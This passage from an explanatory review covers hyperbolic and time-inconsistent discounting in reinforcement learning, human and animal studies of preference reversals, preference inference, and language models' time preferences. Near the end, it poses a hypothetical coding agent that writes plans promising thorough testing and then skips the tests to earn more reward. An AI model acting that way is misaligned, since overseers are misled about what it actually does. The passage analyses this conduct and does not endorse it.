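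The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on how well its beliefs match the environment. With k set to twice the correct value, its error rose to 0.493. When the hidden risks came from a uniform distribution instead, its error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 of the exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Pathworld involves only one decision per episode, so naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all act alike.

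Fedus and colleagues then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, the algorithm from the whisky experiment, and trained it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games. It beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of them. To find out why, they trained a control agent that had the same ten heads but chose its actions with a single discount factor. The control did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant, so acting on hyperbolic values added little or nothing. The gain seems to come from the extra learning targets, since a network that has to predict returns over several horizons may form a more useful representation of the game.

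Even the extra targets had mixed effects. In the full set of games, the control outscored Rainbow on *Seaquest*, 64,985 to 11,792, but scored only 889 on *Private Eye*, where Rainbow scored 21,591. Each game had only three training runs.

The settings that Fedus and colleagues list for these agents also weaken the test of hyperbolic discounting. They use k = 0.01 but no discount factor above 0.99, because factors very close to 1 can make learning unstable. Cutting off the integral at 0.99 gives weights proportional to 0.99ᵗ/(1 + 0.01t). A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 18% of an immediate one, instead of the 50% it would under hyperbolic discounting.

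### Keeping track of elapsed time

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, criticise this approach because its policy does not depend on how much time has passed. In the earlier choice between a reward of 2 now and 3 a step later, the best plan under the initial hyperbolic weights is to take the 2 if the choice comes at the start of the episode, but to wait for the 3 if it comes two steps in. An agent that restarts its discounting at every step always takes the 2.

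If the weights come from an unknown risk of death, restarting the clock is a mistake, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. After two steps, the agent's chance of surviving one more is 3/4, so waiting for the reward of 3 is worth 2.25. An agent that restarts the clock still treats this chance as 1/2. An agent that keeps the clock running needs no resolve, because its preferences are consistent, like those of the earlier agent whose risk of death varied with age. An agent that is simply impatient has no such evidence, and for it the dispute between resolute and sophisticated choice remains.

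Schultheis and colleagues also say that a static policy fails to model preference reversals. This is true of a choice that changes with elapsed time, as in the example. But the static policy is the better model of broken plans. Someone who plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes the smaller one behaves like the agent with the static policy, which restarts its clock. The time-dependent agent never does this.

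Their alternative works in continuous time and gives every state x a separate value at every time t. If S(t) is the discount function, the agent at time t weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). When nothing is random, the best value V satisfies

α(t)·V = max [ R + ∂V/∂t + f·∂V/∂x ],

where R is the rate of reward, f is the speed at which the chosen action moves the state, and α(t) is the rate at which the discount weights are falling. (Random movement adds another term.) This is a continuous version of the Bellman equation. Under exponential discounting, α is constant and the term ∂V/∂t disappears, so the agent doesn't need a clock.

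Schultheis and colleagues approximate V with a neural network, which they train to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at random states and times. The method needs a known model of the environment, and the hyperbolic weights must fall fast enough to have a finite total. The researchers tested the method on two simulated problems and also used it to estimate an agent's discount function from its decisions.

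### Six plans for one grid

The grid problem of Moghimi and colleagues has six goals along a diagonal. The agent starts in a corner and can move only up or right, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal. Where the table gives two payoffs for a goal, they are equally likely. The risk-averse agents have exponential utility, with λ = 0.5 for mild aversion and 1.5 for strong aversion. The exponential discount factor is 0.8, and the hyperbolic discounting parameter k is 1.

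| Goal | Payoff | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Risk-neutral, hyperbolic |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | Risk-neutral, exponential |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Mildly averse, exponential |
| 4 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.13 | Strongly averse, exponential |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Mildly averse, hyperbolic |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Strongly averse, hyperbolic |

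These are exact calculations of the best plan at the start, but an agent that reconsiders on the way may abandon that plan. With the same payoffs, the mildly averse hyperbolic agent sets out for goal 5 because it values goal 5 at 3.23 and goal 3 at 2.90. If it restarts its discounting after three moves, it values goal 3 at 4.71 and goal 5 at 4.19, so it switches to goal 3.

The mildly averse exponential agent also switches goals, but to a farther one. It sets out for goal 3, but after three moves it prefers goal 4 by 8.19 to 7.79. When the agent measures delays from the present, it discounts all the payoffs less, so the gap between 40 and 10 matters more and the safe 20 becomes more attractive. A fixed aversion to risk can therefore produce reversals even when the discounting is exponential.

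Moghimi and colleagues prevent both reversals by letting the policy depend on time. For a risk-neutral agent in a deterministic problem, the optimal values satisfy

Qₜ(s, a) = r + [d(t + 1)/d(t)]·max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′).

Moghimi and colleagues use ten heads for large problems, as Fedus and colleagues do, but change the heads' weights during the episode. After t steps, they multiply each head's original weight by γᵗ and rescale the results. At the gym door, this averages γ·(−16 + 30γ) over all discount factors, which gives 2, the resolute chooser's value for exercising. The policy that Moghimi and colleagues call time-consistent is therefore the resolute one.

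In the grid, ten heads were enough for the approximation to find the best hyperbolic plan for all three attitudes to risk. Six heads were enough for two of the attitudes, and three heads for one.

### Saving for two goals

In another experiment, Moghimi and colleagues train an investor that starts with 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios in every period. The investor can buy a goal for 100 halfway through and another, worth twice as much, for 150 at the end. Over 30 periods, a risk-neutral investor that didn't discount bought the early goal in 23% of simulations, compared with 28% with γ = 0.99 and 44% with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05. An investor that considered only the worst 10% of outcomes nearly always bought the early goal if it could, whichever way it discounted.

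The experiment doesn't show a preference reversal that exponential discounting fails to capture, although Moghimi and colleagues present the rise to 44% as one. Rewards arrive only in periods 15 and 30, where the hyperbolic weights are about 0.57 and 0.40, so the later reward counts for 70% as much as the earlier one. An exponential discounter with γ of about 0.9765 would have the same ratio and would therefore rank every policy the same way. The hyperbolic investor was simply more impatient than the exponential ones in the comparison.

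### Resolute agents on Atari

Moghimi and colleagues also trained their agent on 50 Atari games, with k = 0.05 and three runs per game. They compared it with four others:

| Comparison agent | Games in which the resolute agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts its clock, can't observe the time | 39 | 18.1% |
| Restarts its clock, observes the time | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten heads, acts on the largest γ | 36 | 17.0% |
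| One head, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The first of these agents follows the method of Fedus and colleagues. The second tests whether the resolute agent did better only because it could observe the time. Observing the time seems to explain part of the gain, since the mean improvement falls from 39.9% to 15.7%.

The rest of the resolute agent's advantage may not come from keeping to a plan, because the agent also becomes more patient as a game goes on. After 1,000 steps, exact hyperbolic weights with k = 0.05 make a reward 100 steps away worth 91% as much as an immediate one. For an agent that restarts its clock, the figure is always 17%. Moghimi and colleagues report mean returns based on clipped rewards, which are limited in size, and don't say that they weight these returns hyperbolically. If the returns are unweighted totals, they favour patient agents whether or not those agents keep to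 a plan. The agent that acted on the largest γ was patient too, but it couldn't observe the time. A patient exponential agent that could observe the time would be a better test.

### Learning an equilibrium

Other researchers train agents to reach the sophisticated solution. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) study agents in continuous time whose objective may depend on the date and state from which they judge it, or on a nonlinear function of an expected outcome. This covers non-exponential discounting and the mean-variance objective. Their method learns from observed trajectories without a known model of the environment, unlike the policy-iteration methods in the section on discounting.

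To define an equilibrium policy π, they suppose that the agent deviates for a short time h and then returns to π. If J is the agent's objective as judged at that moment, the requirement is

lim inf [ J(π) − J(deviate for h, then π) ]/h ≥ 0 as h → 0.

In other words, no brief deviation may bring a gain in proportion to its length.

The algorithm keeps estimates of how the agent's current policy will turn out, as judged from different dates and states, and alternates between two stages. The first stage holds these estimates fixed and adds them to the reward, which produces an ordinary control problem without any inconsistency. It then improves the policy for this problem by a gradient method. The second stage holds the policy fixed and updates the estimates until they match the outcomes the policy produces. If neither stage changes anything, the policy is an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues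 prove that the updates in the second stage converge under certain assumptions, but this doesn't guarantee that alternating between the stages converges.

The policy always picks the same action in a given situation, so the learner explores by trying actions close to that one. An entropy bonus like the one described earlier would also encourage exploration, but it would change the problem, and sampling random actions in continuous time is difficult.

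Guo and colleagues tested the method on two investment problems whose equilibrium they could calculate by other means. The first uses the mean-variance objective. After 10,000 episodes, the learned policy and its value were close to the exact ones, and the method was faster, more accurate and more stable than a learner with random policies. But they had given the learner the correct form of the solution, so it only had to find the right numbers. In the second problem, an investor with non-exponential discounting tries to track a target. A neural network with a partly prescribed structure again came close to the known equilibrium, but its results varied more between runs than those of a comparable learner with exponential discounting.

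### What a score can decide

Guo and colleagues measure success by closeness to an equilibrium, so a policy that does well by that measure can look like a failure by another. In the earlier coin example, a mean-variance agent that has learned the equilibrium takes the sure 1 after tails, although gambling was the better plan before the toss. The agent has learned correctly, because the goal was a policy that its later self would carry out.

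In the gym example, the results depend heavily on the measure used. The last row gives the most the agent could gain at any point by changing one action, judged by its preferences at that moment and given what it will do afterwards.

| Measure | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return by the initial weights | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of rewards without discounting | −1 | 0 | 13 |
| Largest gain from changing one action | 1 | 0 | 1 |

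A resolute policy maximises the first measure by definition, so if an experiment ranks another policy above it on that measure, the learning algorithm has failed or the estimate is inaccurate. A sophisticated policy scores zero on the last measure, also by definition. Neither result gives an agent at the gym door a reason to exercise or to go home. (The shutdown experiments had a similar feature, since DReST agents did best on neutrality, which their reward directly encouraged.)

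The definitions don't guarantee that a resolute agent will have the highest undiscounted total. If the Atari scores are such totals, they are an empirical finding about how these agents perform, which a designer who wants high scores can use. But, like the measures of loss in the section on discounting, the total can't be used to determine which policy is rational.

An unknown risk of death is an exception, because an agent's earlier and later selves can both accept the reward it collects before dying as a measure of performance. In a version of Pathworld that let agents choose again along the way, researchers could use this measure to compare agents that keep track of time with agents that restart their clocks. Those that keep track of time should collect more reward, because they learn from having survived.

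## Behavioural studies of people, animals and language models

Researchers who study animals and people have to infer from choices alone whether a preference reversed and why, whereas a programmer can look up a simulated agent's discount function.

### Pigeons and delayed food

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, let six hungry pigeons choose between two keys. A peck on the green key gave the bird 2 seconds at a food hopper after a delay of D seconds. A peck on the white key gave it 4 seconds at the hopper after a delay of D + 4 seconds. Either peck turned off both keys, so the bird couldn't change its mind. Every trial lasted a minute, so choosing the sooner food didn't make the next trial start sooner.

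With D close to zero, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. With longer delays, all six switched to the larger one on most or all trials. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this switch, but exponential discounting would not. If k is 1 per second and value is proportional to feeding time, a hyperbolic discounter values the smaller reward at about 2 and the larger at 0.8 when D is near zero. When D is 12 seconds, the values are 0.15 and 0.24. The preference changes at D = 3 seconds.

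When D returned to almost zero, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. At least for those two, preference therefore depended on something about the preceding months of trials as well as on the delays.

None of these pigeons formed a plan and then dropped it, since each peck was final. In an earlier experiment that came closer to testing self-control, ten pigeons could peck a key in advance to remove the tempting option. Three of them learned to use the key, and they left it alone when pecking it removed nothing. They acted as a sophisticated chooser would, though a bird could learn this habit without predicting its own later behaviour.

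### People who choose twice

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the delays to both became shorter. Ainslie notes that people did not show this pattern when experimenters paid them small sums during a session, but did when the reward was relief from a loud noise.

Most experiments on people ask each person, at one time, about several pairs of rewards with different delays, and compare the answers. Dynamic inconsistency concerns how a person judges the same pair at two different times. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, collected both kinds of evidence from the same 128 people. On four successive Tuesdays, participants chose between a sum of money and £1 more a week later, and each week one in fifteen of them received what they had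 chosen. The table shows how many chose the smaller sum.

| Pair | Asked in week 1 | Asked when the smaller sum was immediate |
|---|---|---|
| £20 or £21 | 47% | 47% (also week 1) |
| £21 or £22 | 38% | 41% |
| £22 or £23 | 39% | 37% |
| £23 or £24 | 38% | 39% |

The first column shows the usual sign of hyperbolic discounting, since people chose the smaller sum most often when it was immediate. Yet when the other pairs came due, people were hardly more likely to take the smaller sum than they had been in week 1. Between each person's earliest and latest choices for the same pair, there were 44 switches from the larger sum to the smaller and 42 in the other direction.

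In a second experiment, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later they had an unexpected chance to choose again, when the $20 certificate would arrive within an hour. Nineteen people became less patient and 20 became more patient.

Earlier studies that asked people to choose twice had conflicting results. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered patients in a drug-treatment programme a choice between money on Friday and 25% more on Monday. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered people fruit or junk food, a week ahead and again just before they ate. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) offered money to business students.

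| Study | Became less patient | Became more patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, money | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, gift certificates | 19 | 20 |

The snack study shows the clearest shift, and it is the only one in which people consumed the reward as soon as they got it. Someone who receives a gift certificate today may not spend it for a month, so getting one immediately may not be very tempting. The studies in the last two rows are good evidence against a general tendency to reverse, but they provide little evidence about food or drugs.

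### Changes of mind with a reason

Even the lopsided results may not show dynamic inconsistency, because people learn things between the two choices. One participant in the gift-certificate study took the $20 after realising that her husband's birthday was coming up. Read and colleagues also discuss a study of women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia and changed their minds during labour. Almost all of them were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain.

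Such news need not push people in both directions equally. Suppose $125 on Monday is worth 125 to someone whatever happens, while $100 on Friday is worth 130 to her if an urgent bill arrives before then and 70 if it doesn't. If the chance of a bill is 60%, the Friday money is worth 106 on average, so she plans to wait until Monday. Six out of ten people like her will get a bill and take the money on Friday instead, and nobody will switch the other way. All of them are following the best policy for someone who might get a bill.

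Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that earlier studies had often treated as one. Preferences are *stationary* if delaying two payments by the same amount of time doesn't change how a person ranks them. They are *time-invariant* if she judges the same delays the same way whenever she is asked. They are *time-consistent* if her ranking of two payments on fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third.

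Suppose a student wants at least $105 next week to give up $100 today, but says she would accept $102 for the same one-week wait starting in four weeks. Her preferences are not stationary. If she still accepts $102 after four weeks, she is time-consistent but not time-invariant. If she asks for $105 instead, the opposite is true.

Halevy asked university students questions like these, and asked them again four or five weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences. An experimenter who had asked only once would have wrongly suspected a quarter of the consistent students of inconsistency and missed about half of the inconsistent ones.

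Stationarity is also much harder to defend than time consistency as a requirement of rationality. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. Read and colleagues give the example of a boy who wants to buy a birthday present for his girlfriend in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the birthday will be over by then, but he would rather have $110 in 30 weeks than $100 in 26. His preferences violate stationarity, but they don't change as time passes.

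### Uncertainty and similarity

A person may also discount the future because she doesn't trust the payer. Suppose she can take $100 in cash now or a cheque for $110 in four weeks, and she is 85% sure that the payer's cheques are good. The cheque is worth $93.50 on average, so she takes the cash. If the choice is between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks, both payments are cheques, so she prefers the larger one. If she finds after 26 weeks that the first cheque is good, the second probably is too, so she keeps to her plan, like the earlier agent that learns from surviving an unknown risk.

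This explanation fits the pigeons less well, because their food always came and they had eleven months to learn this. They might still follow a rule that suited their ancestors. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) argue that hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to hazards, but report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals.

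In another group of theories, people compare the delays with each other instead of discounting each reward separately. A participant in the gift-certificate study explained that an extra two weeks "doesn't seem so bad" after a wait of three weeks, but seems like a lot when the alternative is an hour. The pigeons faced delays of about 0 and 4 seconds in one condition and 12 and 16 seconds in another. The second pair is more alike, so the pigeons may choose based on the amount of food.

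People who choose in this way have a different problem from hyperbolic discounters, whose preferences at any one moment still form a ranking. Suppose someone treats two delays as similar if the longer is less than one and a half times the shorter. She takes the larger sum when the delays are similar and the sooner sum when they are not. She then prefers $101 in five weeks to $100 in four, and $102 in seven weeks to $101 in five. But delays of four and seven weeks are not similar, so she prefers $100 in four weeks to $102 in seven. Her preferences form a cycle, which exposes her to a money pump before any time has passed.

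Temptation may also depend on what people can see and smell. Read and colleagues describe George Loewenstein's theory that the smell of frying bacon makes someone want bacon, however long it will take to cook. Food that is available now is usually also in view, so experiments can easily confuse the effect of immediate availability with the effect of seeing the food. If Loewenstein is right, a dieter's preferences may change when she enters the kitchen and change back when she leaves, and a discount function wrongly describes her problem.

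A preference reversal doesn't by itself show that anyone was irrational. An experimenter first has to rule out new information and distrust as causes. Even a reversal caused by impatience alone doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about resolute and sophisticated choice.

### Inferring what someone wants

These distinctions matter for machines that learn goals from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's choices, and it usually assumes that the agent chooses well apart from random mistakes. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a program that makes this assumption will infer that she values smoking.

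*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* replaces that assumption with explicit models of naive and sophisticated hyperbolic planners. The task takes place on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a donut can be pleasant immediately and a salad beneficial later.

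The same preferences can lead a naive agent and a sophisticated agent to take different routes. Suppose k is 1, donuts give a reward of 10 on arrival, and the cafe gives 6 on arrival and 16 a step later. The short route to the cafe takes nine steps and passes a donut store after six. At the start, the cafe has a discounted value of 2.05 and the donuts 1.43. One step from the store, the donuts are worth 5 and the cafe 3.87, so the naive agent sets out for the cafe but ends up eating donuts. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes an eleven-step route that avoids the store, because reaching the cafe that way is still worth 1.73 at the start, more than the 1.43 for the donuts.

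The program reverses this reasoning. It takes many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, amounts of random error and types of planner, and calculates how probable each is given the observed walk. If the agent heads for the cafe and then turns into the donut store, the program infers that she either makes many random errors or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. If she takes the long way round and the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

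The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the agent liked the cafe and knew the area, and rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, people wrote their own explanations without that background. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for people and the program, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Inconsistency explains these walks only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

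In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people said that she did. These figures are hard to compare directly because the program's is a degree of confidence and the other is a share of people. If everyone had been 59% confident, everyone should have picked the cafe. With 50 answers, 54% is also too close to half to show a majority in the wider population. The result is still evidence against the idea that people judge preferences simply by what someone chooses most often, since anyone who did so would have said donuts.

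Human judgement was the only standard for the inferences in these experiments, because the agent was a drawing on a map and had no real desires to check them against.

### Behaviour that fits several goals

Skalse and Abate show that many rewards fit the same behaviour, even when an observer has unlimited data from one environment and knows the agent's discount function and how it plans. They assume that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), so the observer also sees how strongly the agent favours one action over another.

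The table illustrates this with the gym example. Each row gives a set of rewards, with going home always worth 0. The last column gives the best plan for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9.

| Rewards | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Same naive behaviour | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |
| Same sophisticated behaviour | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go home at once |

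A naive hyperbolic agent with the original rewards buys a membership and usually goes home. An agent that enjoys buying memberships, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it does the same. Both agents have Q-values of 1 for buying and −1 for exercising, so an observer cannot distinguish them by their behaviour in this environment. A program designed to help by working out what a patient version of the agent would do might therefore push someone to exercise who gets no benefit from it.

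Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. In almost any episodic environment, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents unless the agent's weight on the next step equals γ. For the gym agent that exception is γ = 1/2, and even then the problem still occurs in some environments.

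An exponential discounter's reward is ambiguous too, but if the observer keeps the same γ, every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same optimal policies. The policies can differ when the observer learns a reward under one discount function and plans with another. Tannira and Bettencourt point out a related ambiguity, that slower reward growth looks the same as faster discounting. If someone stops waiting because the discounted reward is losing 2% a week, the reward itself may be growing by 3% against a discount rate of 5%, or by 1% against a rate of 3%.

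The restaurant program avoids some of this by assuming that only restaurants have utility, whereas Skalse and Abate allow a reward for any step. Observing the agent in another environment can also help. If the gym agent could get the later benefit without exercising, an observer would soon see whether she wanted it.

### Language models' answers about money

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' time preferences by asking them to choose between a sum of money now and another sum after a delay. They estimated from the answers how much each delay reduced the value of money. A hyperbolic curve fitted the estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o better than an exponential one.

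GPT-4o doesn't receive the money or wait for it, so its choices are answers to a questionnaire. They all compare the present with some later date, as in studies that question people only once. Halevy showed that such answers are a poor guide to whether people will change their minds. They are a better guide for a language model in one respect. If developers have frozen the model and each conversation starts afresh, its answers are time-invariant, meaning that it will answer the same question in the same way next month, apart from random variation. If the hyperbolic curve also governs its choices between two future payments, those choices are not stationary, and by Halevy's result they must be inconsistent. The model would recommend waiting while both payments were distant, then recommend the smaller, earlier one when it came due.

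An agent that keeps a record of its earlier choice faces a different question, one that includes the record. It might stick to that choice, as a resolute chooser would, or treat the record as irrelevant.

The way a prompt presents the options can also affect a model's choices, as the order of the options did in the first shutdown experiments with language models. A discount curve describes a model's preferences only if it stays roughly the same when the experimenter reorders the options or writes "30 days" instead of "one month".

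### From training objectives to conduct

Developers don't train language models to have a hyperbolic discount function. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose the discount factor, γ, for computational convenience. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, it scored each complete answer and gave every token in it the same credit. A correct answer earned the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100, so γ was in effect 1 within each answer.

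Such an objective is time-consistent, but it covers only what happens within one answer, so it gives a model no reason to prefer $110 next month to $100 today. The model may answer such questions the way people do because it learned from text people wrote. Even within one answer, the theorem that naive, sophisticated and resolute choice coincide applies to optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal.

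A model's stated plan may also be weak evidence of what it prefers. Suppose developers train a coding agent on two tasks. In the first, graders give it a point for writing a plan that includes thorough testing. In the second, it earns a point for working code and loses 0.2 if it spends time on tests. If its code usually works without tests, the best policy is to include tests in the plan and skip them when coding. An agent that does this doesn't follow its plan, but its preferences haven't reversed, because it never preferred testing.

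Experimenters would have to test such an agent for dynamic inconsistency by observing its behaviour. They could let it choose a plan in a task where its choices affect its results, then let it choose again later with no new information. They could do this both with and without giving it a record of the plan. At the start, they could also offer to remove the tempting option in exchange for a few of the agent's points, like the pigeons' extra key. An agent that refuses the offer and then gives in is behaving naively. An agent that accepts when it would otherwise give in, and refuses when it would not, is acting on a correct prediction of its own behaviour.
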